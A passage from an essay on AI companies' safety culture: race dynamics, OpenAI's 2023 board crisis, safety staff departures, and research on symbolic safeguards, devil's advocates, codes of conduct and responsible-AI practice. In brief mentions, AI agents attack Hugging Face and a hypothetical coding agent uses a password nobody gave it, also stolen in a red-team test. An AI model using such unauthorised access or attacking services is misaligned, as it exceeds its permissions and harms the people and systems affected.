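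Real companies face this choice many times, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each company is careful until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later round. A company that rushes first gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, so it has no reason to rush if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. But this works only if each company can see what the other is doing. At a conference late in 2026, Altman said he did not know whether Anthropic's approach was safe, adding, "I think they also don't really know what we're doing". TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* also quotes his complaint about "the race dynamic in the fog of war".

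The payoffs in the table cover only the two companies, so they leave out harm to the public unless a court or a law turns it into a cost for the companies. This is the economic case for liability. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same week as Altman's remarks, alleging that it had failed to adequately contain experimental AI systems. OpenAI disputes this. If Bonta wins, developers will have a better idea of how large *c* is.

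According to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), a podcaster asked Altman why several of OpenAI's founders and executives had left to start competing projects. He answered that the stakes are so high that many people come to trust only themselves to build the technology. If he is right, worry about safety can add competitors and so increase the pressure on all of them. He still thinks it is much better for the world to have several companies competing, because he fears that one company or country could gain too much power.

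### The failed removal of Sam Altman

Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on her experience of a failed check to argue for outside structures. In November 2023 she was one of four OpenAI board members who voted to dismiss Altman. On paper, few companies had a stronger check on their chief executive, because the board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the commercial company. This arrangement was supposed to let directors put the mission ahead of profit.

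Altman's removal as OpenAI's chief executive lasted about five days. Some 700 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. The Decoder recounts that Toner and other board members eventually resigned, which allowed Altman to return. Staff had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman says they supported him because he had brought together people who shared a mission. Either motive would have led staff to threaten to leave, so the threat alone cannot show which mattered more.

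The board also lacked information. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* examines her claim that Altman had for years made the board's job difficult by withholding information and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She and another former director, Tasha McCauley, wrote in The Economist that senior leaders had privately accused him of cultivating "a toxic culture of lying". According to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner thinks some of those leaders have since tried to minimise what they told the board.

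Safety may not have been the immediate reason for the dismissal. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, notes in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the board complained of a lack of candour, and that a later review by the law firm WilmerHale found a "breakdown in trust". In its summary of that review, OpenAI denied that concerns about product safety had prompted the decision. The episode is therefore better evidence about whether a board can restrain a chief executive than about how OpenAI weighed any particular hazard.

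The failure may also have affected the culture. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the removal of three board members who focused on the safety of highly capable AI "sort of sealed the deal". He said the company's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence, and described a chilling effect on publishing research about the risks. This fits the view that culture follows power, although Kokotajlo said his concerns about the changing culture had begun before the dismissal.

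Toner said on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* in November 2026 that she would of course vote the same way again. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports her argument that people are in quite a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants structures that involve more people with more perspectives. Her point holds even if Altman is entirely trustworthy, because his successor might not be.

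But more structure would not have been enough in 2023. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they depended on him for information, and without his staff there would have been little left to govern. An effective check would need its own access to the facts and authority that the company could not escape. A regulator or a court might have both. The day after the midterm elections, Toner observed that the industry's spending against candidates who talked of regulating AI had not worked very well, so such a check may be politically possible in the United States.

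### Status and reporting lines

Staff can feel pressure without a threat or a bonus. In testimonies gathered by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, one complaint is that AI companies celebrate builders more than people who urge caution. A collection of testimonies cannot show how common this is, but ambitious people notice whom their colleagues admire. Robinson described a similar pressure inside OpenAI, complaining of a sprint from launch to launch that leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

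Reporting lines determine who settles conflicts between safety and speed. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that the company had placed safety under a research lead.

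OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly, which made safety work harder to coordinate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes the memo, along with his explanation that the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. That aim is reasonable, because a safety team that sees a model only in the last week before launch can do little except object. Chen was at least open about the pressure.

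One executive now answers for both research progress and safety, which is dangerous because she can settle conflicts between them herself, and people above her may never hear about them. With separate leaders, a dispute would be more likely to reach someone who had to choose openly. The evidence so far does not favour the worst interpretation of this arrangement, since OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra under it, but less visible cases may go differently.

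### Replies from the side of culture

Companies under similar pressure do not all behave alike, which suggests that pressure does not decide everything. In 2022, Anthropic and OpenAI were building nearly the same product. Anthropic delayed the release of its chatbot Claude to avoid adding to the excitement about AI, while OpenAI released ChatGPT. A paper that Toner co-authored praised Anthropic for the delay, and The Decoder reports that Altman criticised her over the paper before OpenAI's board, of which she was a member, tried to remove him.

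The contrast was less clear by late 2026. TheWrap reported that Anthropic was about to list its shares on the stock market, while OpenAI had ruled out doing so that year, citing safety. This time OpenAI held back, though its finances may have differed from Anthropic's and safety may not have been its real reason. Still, the two cases suggest that leaders have some freedom in how they respond to pressure, and that a company's reputation for caution does not reliably predict what they will do.

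OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. California's lawsuit came later, so it cannot have caused the change, although the company may well have expected legal trouble. Shame, prudence and fear of liability would each have led to the same decision.

Another reply is that AI companies depend on scarce staff, who can leave. OpenAI's staff showed their power in 2023, when they overturned a board decision within days. But they used it to bring back a chief executive, and nothing guarantees that staff with shares in a company will use their power to make it more cautious. When the more cautious staff resign one at a time, the company loses the people most likely to object. Kokotajlo estimated in 2024 that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of highly capable AI had left. By August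 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), the company had also lost its head of ethics and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams.

Employers also have power over staff. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that they had mishandled sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, denies that it has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the investigation. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees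 may become more cautious about what they say. Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) treats the dismissals as a warning against letting them do so.

Some staff seem to agree that they cannot restrain the race alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes Wang saying she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the leading AI companies. In terms of the game, they were asking for a burden on every company at once.

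The objection that outside rules depend on insiders to carry them out is harder to answer. Boeing's employees did much of the regulator's checking, and OpenAI's directors depended on what its chief executive told them. The assessors that AI companies have agreed to embed will face the same difficulty. Interviews with engineers who lacked the authority to act on their concerns suggest that a rule can also fail when the person who understands the problem cannot stop the work.

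The expected penalty for rushing in the game also depends on how candidly staff report. A penalty of 15 with a 10 per cent chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 1.5, which is enough to deter rushing. If staff learn to leave awkward details out of their reports, and the chance of detection falls to 5 per cent, the expected penalty drops to 0.75 and rushing becomes the better choice again. A larger penalty could restore deterrence, but it would also give people a stronger reason to keep quiet. Legislators can partly offset this by protecting whistleblowers and punishing concealment more severely than error.

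## The case that culture cannot be installed

A company trying to improve its culture, whether out of conviction or because a court has fined it, would probably survey its staff, publish a statement of values, require new documents and appoint someone to challenge decisions. Sceptics think such a programme treats culture as a missing part that a company can install. They suspect that it often leaves decisions unchanged while making everyone feel safer.

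### Susan Silbey's critique

In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), Susan Silbey, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined how people had come to talk about safety culture. She found more than 2,250 articles that mentioned it between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the decade before and none before 1980. Many people who used the term treated culture as an attitude that causes safe behaviour and that managers can measure with a questionnaire and improve with training. High-reliability researchers treated it more as a product of good organisational design.

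Silbey rejects both ideas. Like most sociologists and anthropologists, she thinks people continually make and remake culture as they interpret their situation and act on it. A new rule becomes one more thing for them to interpret. If a company orders staff to report "anomalies", they still have to work out together what counts as an anomaly and whom a report would annoy. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins made a similar complaint in *The use and abuse of culture* (2018), a talk for Australia's workplace safety agency. He criticised the way safety professionals use a concept that had been central to his discipline for a century.

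Silbey worries that measuring attitudes puts responsibility on individuals, often those with the least authority. In March 2005, an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP named worker fatigue as a root cause, although workers were also tired at refineries that had no major accident. An independent panel blamed the fatigue on managers, who relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people. BP had also been reassured by improving figures for personal injuries such as slips and falls, which were a poor measure of whether the plant itself was dangerous.

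The panel used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages. Silbey cites this as a sign that the term had become a mantra. But the panel used it to criticise the company's board and underfunding of safety, so talk of culture can also direct blame at a company's leaders.

Her most useful complaint is that people who promote safety culture hardly mention power or conflicting interests. Managers tell staff that everyone gains from safety, but not everyone gains equally. A junior worker who knows about a hazard may be unable to convince anyone senior, and a campaign to improve attitudes gives that worker no more authority.

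Silbey's historical argument is weaker. She observes that talk of safety culture spread while governments were weakening regulation and workers were losing their unions. She does not claim that one trend caused another, but suggests that they suited one another because they all left individuals to bear more of the risk. However, the term was introduced by an international nuclear safety body, which was not trying to weaken oversight. Mentions of the term may also have grown partly because the databases hold more text from recent years.

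Kroll and colleagues apply her critique to AI, including her warning that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install. In their example, a junior pilot overrides a senior one. Culture can make this acceptable, but the override will hold only if the airline has already decided to take a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Before the Challenger disaster, a few engineers repeatedly warned that the cold increased the risk of failure, but the shuttle launched anyway.

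Supporters of culture could accept much of this. The sailors on the aircraft carriers Weick described had the authority to stop flight operations as well as permission to speak. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of team training substantially improve safety by helping crews overcome hierarchy. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a company can expect fewer accidents if its staff have the attitudes but not the authority.

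### How a safeguard becomes a ritual

Kroll and colleagues draw on three older bodies of work to explain how a safeguard can survive after it has stopped affecting decisions. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures, such as departments and procedures, because outsiders expect them. If a structure gets in the way of the work, managers keep it for show and let the work carry on without it.

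Michael Power, a British scholar of accounting, studied how auditing affects organisations and wrote of "expensive but meaningless rituals". Auditors cannot watch all the work, so they check whether the organisation has a system for checking it. The organisation learns to produce records that satisfy the auditors, and everyone takes comfort from the result.

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman examined how employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination without spelling out how employers should comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and courts increasingly accepted these as evidence of compliance. This is symbolic compliance if the offices and procedures don't change the decisions they are meant to govern.

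The same thing could happen to a model card, a document that describes what an AI model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. Suppose the company with the coding agent starts publishing one with each release because its customers have started asking for them. For the first release, the engineer who ran the tests fills in the card, and the launch lead reads it before he decides.

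But the company releases a new version every six weeks, and testing usually finishes the night before. By the fourth release, a technical writer is filling in the sheet a week after the launch, using the previous one as a template. The sheet no longer has any connection with the decision, although nobody chose this.

An auditor then samples ten releases, finds ten completed sheets and gives the company full marks. Her checklist does not require her to check when they were written. Managers notice that a missing sheet would lose marks but a vague one would not, so the borrowed password is described only as "may access files in unexpected ways". Later, a large customer and a regulator accept the sheets as proof that the company manages its risks. The company would then lose business if it stopped publishing the sheets, and might also lose business if it made them more candid.

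Nobody in this story has lied, and the people involved may believe the sheets make the agent safer. A better auditor would compare the date on each sheet with the date of the launch decision, and ask whether any sheet had ever delayed a release.

Kroll and colleagues think that documents help only when staff use them to work through design, testing and launch decisions, and that a lot of irrelevant or incorrect documentation can be worse than none. They also note that researchers have hardly studied whether documentation makes AI systems safer. This lack of research weakens the sceptics' case too, since nobody knows what proportion of these sheets are filled in only as a ritual. Even a sheet that nobody read before launch might later help an investigator or a whistleblower.

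A values statement can do more direct harm. In a post on The Fieldbuilder's Blog, a writer familiar with AI safety organisations describes leaders who treat such a document as proof of their culture. If it promises psychological safety, they may cite that promise to contradict an employee who says she is afraid to speak. An anonymous feedback form can similarly reassure leaders that they are open to criticism even if they ignore what people submit. The writer names no organisation and describes no particular case, so the mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence of how common it is. The writer suggests treating the document as a hypothesis about the organisation and revising it when staff report something different.

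### Appointed critics and real dissenters

Another common safeguard is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement, and describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In one experiment, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth had picked a case in which everyone would favour a low award, and all the participants chose less than $150,000. Each participant read arguments that she believed came from the other three, but the experimenters had written them in advance. Two of the others always agreed with her. The third either agreed as well, argued sincerely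 for a high award, or made exactly the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for the position they already held, the opposite of what the technique is meant to achieve.

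The other experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a better devil's advocate would work. Groups discussed a management problem over eight rounds while the experimenters' accomplice typed the dissenting comments from a script. Some groups didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, some knew she disagreed with what she was arguing, and others knew she believed it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

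Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. A devil's advocate who argued the same view in the same words as the sincere dissenter made no significant difference, even when everyone knew she believed it. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a part because they cannot hope to change her mind.

Both experiments measured how people thought, and neither established whether they reached better decisions. But in an experiment with 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey similarly found that real disagreement within a group did more than a devil's advocate to stop people looking only for information that supported their preference. A devil's advocate may still be useful where people already disagree. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) reports that groups were less inclined to persist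 with a losing investment when their members had started with different preferences and one of them also acted as devil's advocate.

Many AI companies use internal red teams, groups assigned to attack a system or plan. Nemeth doubts that red teams can reproduce the effect of real dissent. Collins's *Improving deliberation* finds some evidence that they help in mock trials and war games, but little that they improve group decisions in general. However, Nemeth's experiments kept the arguments identical, so they did not test what happens when a critic discovers something new. If a red team gets a coding agent to steal a password and can repeat the theft in front of the launch lead, it hardly matters whether the testers were sincere. Nemeth's results apply much more when the red team has to argue about what the theft means and whether to postpone the launch. For that task, a company would do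 better to choose someone who already thinks the launch is a mistake.

Sincerity does not give a critic influence, though. The Catholic Church abolished the post of devil's advocate in 1983, but it later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. It listened to him and decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he improved the scrutiny of the evidence, but offers no proof. Kroll and colleagues warn that critics may only appear to provide scrutiny if they lack independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions.

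### Washing and sincere failure

Some critics accuse companies of using safeguards mainly for show. "Ethics washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", means using ethical principles, advisory boards or research to look responsible and discourage regulation without changing the business. "Safetywashing" means presenting something as progress on safety when it is ordinary product improvement or has little to do with the danger. Kroll and colleagues complain that many approaches to AI safety confuse safety with better performance. A more accurate image classifier, for example, can also make surveillance more effective.

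A useless safeguard does not prove either charge, because a ritual can develop without anyone intending to deceive. The best evidence would be what managers did after they learned that it was not working. If the company's managers discover that staff write the documentation sheets after launch and respond by setting an earlier deadline or telling customers, their failure was probably sincere. If they know this and still advertise the sheets as a check on every release, the accusation of washing is fair. Outsiders would usually need internal messages or testimony to find out what managers knew, and a rating of the company's culture based on published documents would not distinguish the two cases.

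A more visible clue is what a company has given up for its safeguard. If it has never delayed a product, lost a customer or paid for an independent check because of the safeguard, outsiders have little reason to believe in it. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra counts against the charge of washing in that instance. Timing is a less reliable clue. A company that announces an ethics board the week before a parliamentary vote may be trying to prevent a law, or it may have begun to take the problem seriously only when politicians did.

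The remedy depends on this distinction. Managers who tried sincerely and failed may only need to hear that the safeguard is not working. Those who are washing already know this, and will probably change only if failing to do so harms their own interests.

### Leaders who bind themselves

The psychologist James Reason, who wrote on industrial accidents, was far more hopeful than Silbey. He granted in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998) that a culture evolves gradually with local conditions, past events and the character of leaders. But he also concluded that "we can socially engineer its development" through practical measures applied day to day (quoted in Bud's Offshore Energy, *More on Safety Culture*, 2010). He had explained why in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997): shared practices shape an organisation's culture more than shared values do. If so, managers should start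 by changing what people do and let their assumptions follow, as Schein's account would also suggest.

Some of Silbey's own evidence supports Reason. She cites Diane Vaughan's comparison of NASA with American air traffic control, where staff, unlike those at NASA, openly discussed even the most minor mishaps. Vaughan found that this routine made air traffic control better at examining itself and noticing trouble. Managers elsewhere could introduce such a routine, though they could not be sure how their staff would interpret it.

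Leaders can also make a precommitment, deciding in advance what will happen if a stated condition is met. The company with the coding agent could decide in January that if an agent uses a password nobody gave it, the company will delay the launch by at least two weeks, and that only the board can waive the delay, in writing. Kroll and colleagues think such arrangements can work if leaders make it hard for themselves to change their minds, as with the error budgets some software companies use to decide when to halt launches.

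This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that deliberate change never alters conduct, but Silbey denied only that anyone could confidently engineer a culture to prevent disasters. The password rule works by changing who can stop a launch, whatever people's attitudes are, so its success would support her emphasis on power. A board that adopts such a rule can usually repeal it, however, so in that respect power would stay where it was. Kroll and colleagues accept that a company can keep an internal commitment when this serves its longer-term business interests. Where safety conflicts with both its short-term and long-term interests, they think that regulation or some other outside force has to bind it.

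Staff will also interpret the rule, as Silbey would expect. After two or three delayed launches, someone may argue that leaving a password in an old settings file counts as giving it to the agent. If colleagues accept this, the rule will stay in force but rarely delay anything.

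## Do written values change what people do?

Most published values, such as "integrity" or "safety first", are far vaguer than a rule against borrowed passwords, which at least specifies what should happen when an agent uses one. Some economists still think a vague value can work where a precise rule cannot. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) gives the example of a firm with a reputation for excellent customer service. An employee who serves one customer slightly worse saves some effort and will probably get away with it. No contract can prevent this, because nobody could prove in court that the service was a little below standard. But a firm that makes good service a value tells its staff not to weigh it against profit at all. It also attracts people who already care about service, and gives colleagues a reason to shun anyone who doesn't. A tester who skims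 a log instead of reading it is in much the same position as this employee.

Written values change what people do only if most colleagues share them and the people at the top follow them. The values on a company's website should therefore matter less than whether its staff believe that managers keep their word.

### Advertised values and employees' experience

To test this, the three economists collected the values that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, advertised on their websites in 2011. They found that 85 per cent had a section on culture. Innovation was the most common value, at 80 per cent, followed by integrity and respect at 70 per cent. The economists found no significant correlation between how prominently a company displayed these values and its short-term or long-term performance. They suspected that claiming a value is so easy that everybody does it.

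They then turned to surveys of employees at more than 1,000 American firms. The surveys measured integrity by how strongly employees agreed that "Management's actions match its words" and "Management is honest and ethical in its business practices", according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Firms whose employees agreed more strongly did modestly better. A firm one standard deviation above average on integrity tended to be 0.19 standard deviations above average on Tobin's Q, which compares a firm's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. If both measures follow a bell curve, a firm that beats 84 per cent of others on integrity would typically beat about 58 per cent of them on Tobin's Q.

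Contented employees may praise everything about their employer, so the researchers adjusted for answers to statements such as "This is a physically safe place to work". The association remained, but as the researchers acknowledge, it does not establish that integrity makes firms successful, since a profitable firm can more easily afford to keep its promises.

The study's main weakness for this question is that it measured financial performance, which does not show whether staff followed the stated values, since a firm can prosper or struggle either way. A preliminary version of the research, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), came closer to measuring conduct. It reported no correlation between the values a company advertised and those its employees, or even its managers, shared. The version published in 2015 kept the conclusion that proclaimed values "appear irrelevant" to performance.

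The employee surveys also showed that public companies scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones. Integrity did not seem to fall when venture-backed firms went public. This exception may be somewhat reassuring for AI companies that plan to sell shares, as Anthropic did in late 2026, although the researchers could not say what caused it.

Donald Sull and colleagues asked more directly whether companies live up to their published values. In *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2020), they compared the official values of more than 500 large organisations with 1.2 million employee reviews on the website Glassdoor. They treated a value as more strongly emphasised if the company listed fewer others. For each of nine common values, they checked whether companies that emphasised it more than others in their industry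 also received more favourable comments about it. All nine correlations were very weak, and four of them, for collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity, were negative.

This is fairly good evidence that nobody can judge a company's conduct from its list of values. Boeing's list, for example, included integrity, quality and safety. But it is much weaker evidence that adopting a value has no effect, because companies may adopt values in response to trouble. Deutsche Bank, for instance, presented integrity as a way to restore trust lost in the financial crisis. Suppose that 40 per cent of a bank's reviewers praise its integrity, that it makes integrity a core value after a scandal, and that the figure then rises to 50 per cent. If a rival that never listed integrity has a steady 60 per cent, comparing the two would suggest that the value did harm, although the first bank improved.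 Following the same companies before and after they adopted a value would avoid this problem. The reviews may also mislead because Glassdoor reviewers are volunteers, and because employees may judge a company more harshly on a value it has promised to uphold.

### Having a code and enforcing it

*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), a meta-analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño, combined well over a hundred studies of unethical choices from some thirty years of research. Combining studies can reveal effects that are too small for any single study to detect. The mere existence of a code of conduct had no detectable effect on unethical choices, but employees made fewer of them where the organisation enforced its code.

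One view is that staff learn what is normal from what their company rewards. If an engineer skips a test required by the code of conduct and is then promoted, her colleagues will treat the test as optional. Many of the nine AI practitioners studied in *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) described limited enforcement of ethical standards.

The meta-analysis counted people's stated intentions as well as their behaviour, and someone who says she would report a fault may not do so. It cannot show that enforcement caused the better choices, because companies that punish breaches may also hire more carefully and have more honest managers. However, its null result on codes deserves more weight than one from a single survey, because a result from so many participants is less likely to be due to chance.

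An experiment can separate the effect of a text from the effect of the company around it. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short descriptions of ethical problems at work, and told some of them to consider the ACM code when deciding what to do. This instruction had no observed effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

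With 168 participants, however, the study could have missed a real difference. If participants were split equally into two groups and opinion on a yes-or-no question was evenly divided, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 15 percentage points either way. A code that changed one in ten people's answers could easily have gone undetected on any one question, though combining the eleven descriptions would give a more precise estimate.

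The decisions were also hypothetical, so the participants had no deadline and no manager to disappoint. A code might help more in a real dispute, where someone can cite it, or it might help less because the pressure is greater. The experiment did not test the effect of working under a code for years. The result counts against the idea that developers will make better decisions just because they have been shown a good code, but it does not rule out that a code helps when managers enforce it.

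### What AI practitioners report

Results from studies of AI work are more mixed. Staff increasingly know what their company's principles require but often cannot carry them out. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build or manage AI systems in companies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's usual name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns.

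Practice seems to have changed considerably over those six years. In the earlier studies, many developers did not regard fairness as relevant to their work. Those who tested for bias often did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal, and one study found that they sometimes discovered problems through water-cooler conversations. From about 2023, researchers more often met staff whose job was to do this work, with regular procedures for testing and documentation. Fairness checklists were rarely part of daily work in the early years, but by 2024 data scientists and product managers were rewriting the items to fit their own projects.

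But more than 120 of the 161 studies mentioned that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than building and launching systems. Teams had too few people and often had to fit their checks into the product developers' schedule. Some ran out of time and could test for bias only superficially. More than 100 studies mentioned guidance that was too abstract to apply to a particular product. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster (2025) similarly concludes from the literature that the barriers lie in whole organisations, while the usual remedies are narrowly technical.

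Even when staff act on a principle such as fairness, their models may be no fairer. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then chose measures that appeared to justify their model. Others tried to prevent sex discrimination by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, but a model may still infer sex from other details, such as a person's previous jobs.

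The review's figures show how many studies mention a problem, not how many companies have it. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two included controlled experiments, so some of the apparent progress may reflect practitioners who have learned what to say about ethics. The nine reviewers were insiders to the field. All had published similar studies, and five worked at Microsoft Research. They note that researchers have studied generative AI much less than older systems, and call for work inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff there may face stronger pressure to launch, or may care more about the risks.

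The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes in-depth interviews, led by Manchester computer scientist Alessia Vlasceanu, with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily identified risks such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and described safeguards they would have liked to add. But they lacked the authority, incentives and support to do so, a situation the researchers call "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Deadlines and rewards favoured speed, and Vlasceanu said that raising concerns harmed people's careers.

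If this is common, more ethics training will achieve little, because it teaches engineers what they already know. But few people tell an interviewer that they do not care about ethics, and the university did not say how many engineers took part when it announced the findings. An engineer may also believe that managers ignored her concern when they in fact considered it and disagreed. Interviewing engineers and managers about the same decision would help, as would the larger survey the researchers plan.

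Commercial pressure is probably only part of the explanation. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) drew on 22 expert interviews and found a gap between principles and practice in how the BBC, a public broadcaster, made AI transparent and explainable.

### OpenAI's changing vocabulary

Outsiders can rarely watch what staff at an AI company do, but they can read what the company publishes. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) analysed 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted words automatically and read the passages that mentioned ethics.

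Only 16 of the 424 website articles, or 3.8 per cent, used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it just once. The article with the most mentions announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. OpenAI's research publications mentioned ethics more often, in 31 of the 180 that the researchers checked. On the website, the count for "safe" and "safety" rose from 121 in 2019 to 687 in 2024, and the count for "risk" rose from 19 to 386. OpenAI therefore came to talk far more about safety and risk, but it did not abandon the language of ethics, which it had hardly used to begin with.

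These are yearly totals, so they will rise if a company publishes more. Words can also have several meanings. "Policy" appeared on the website 143 times in 2017, more than in any later year up to 2024. This was probably because "policy" is also a technical term for how an AI system chooses its actions, and OpenAI was then publishing a lot of research on that subject.

Wilfley and colleagues plausibly argue that a leading company's choice of words affects which risks people notice and whose expertise they consider relevant. If OpenAI describes a problem as one of safety, it may look for a security engineer, but if it calls the same problem one of justice, it may consult the people its product affects. A company's language can also reveal the standards by which it wants to be judged.

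A word count cannot show whether staff meet a company's written standards. If a team tests carefully for racial bias and publishes the results under the heading of safety, a count of the word "ethics" would miss its work. A company can also talk more about safety while employing fewer people to work on it. OpenAI's use of the word "safety" peaked in 2024, despite the departures that Kokotajlo described that year. Evidence about conduct would have to come from staffing, budgets, test records and launch decisions, which researchers could compare with changes in the company's language.

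### Is there really a gap?

All this research assumes that a principle has a meaning before anyone acts on it, and that practice then matches it or falls short. Some scholars reject this assumption. In *The Gaps that Never Were*, Ruster and Davis (2025) point out that people who imagine a gap naturally try to bridge it with toolkits, guidelines and frameworks. A great many of these now exist, yet the problem persists, so Ruster and Davis question the gap metaphor itself.

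In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that people work out what a principle requires when they meet a particular technology, set of data or group of users. Their argument draws on 14 interviews with people who design or oversee AI systems for fighting human trafficking. They chose this field because nearly everyone in it has a strong ethical purpose, so a lack of commitment is unlikely to explain differences between them.

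Three of the participants could all have signed a statement that "we respect privacy", but they understood privacy in very different ways. One had developed a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation, and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so it required no account, did not record internet addresses and had a button for leaving quickly. Another, who investigated traffickers on the dark web, thought privacy meant keeping the collected data secure, and felt free to use whatever he could find about people who exploited others. The third worked on tools for police and border agencies and valued links between personal records, but considered limits on identifying individuals justified even if they made investigations less effective.

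It would be more useful to ask how each of them had interpreted that statement, who could challenge the interpretation, and whether they would change it than to compare their work with the statement, which would reveal little. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* similarly argues that any principle becomes narrower when people turn it into particular actions, because nobody can do everything it might support. It proposes that outsiders consider how easily the narrowing can be reversed and how readily it changes in response to complaints.

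The argument explains why vague principles give so little guidance, but a gap between principles and practice remains. Two of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's participants had decided what responsible work required but could not do it. One was developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea and wanted to spend time with its future users. He knew what his principle meant, but his fellowship provided neither the money nor the contacts to act on it, a difficulty the Manchester engineers would recognise.

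Do-Ngoc and Carmel do not treat every interpretation of a principle as a legitimate way of working out its meaning, which would make the principle impossible to violate. They describe several points at which a concern can be lost: people may fail to notice it, decide that something else matters more, lack the means to act on it or leave it to others, or build in a safeguard that later disappears. One technology developer, for example, held that ethics was the responsibility of whoever applied the technology, not its creator.

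When people's interpretation of a value leads them to give up something useful, that may be a sign that the interpretation is sincere. One team was building a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation. Frontline staff wanted it to store photographs so they could tell apart workers with similar names. The team decided that this put workers at too much risk and left the photographs out. The evidence for this, as for the rest of the study, is participants' own accounts. Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not observe the systems in use or interview trafficking survivors, who might have disagreed about what protected them.

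### When written values did change behaviour

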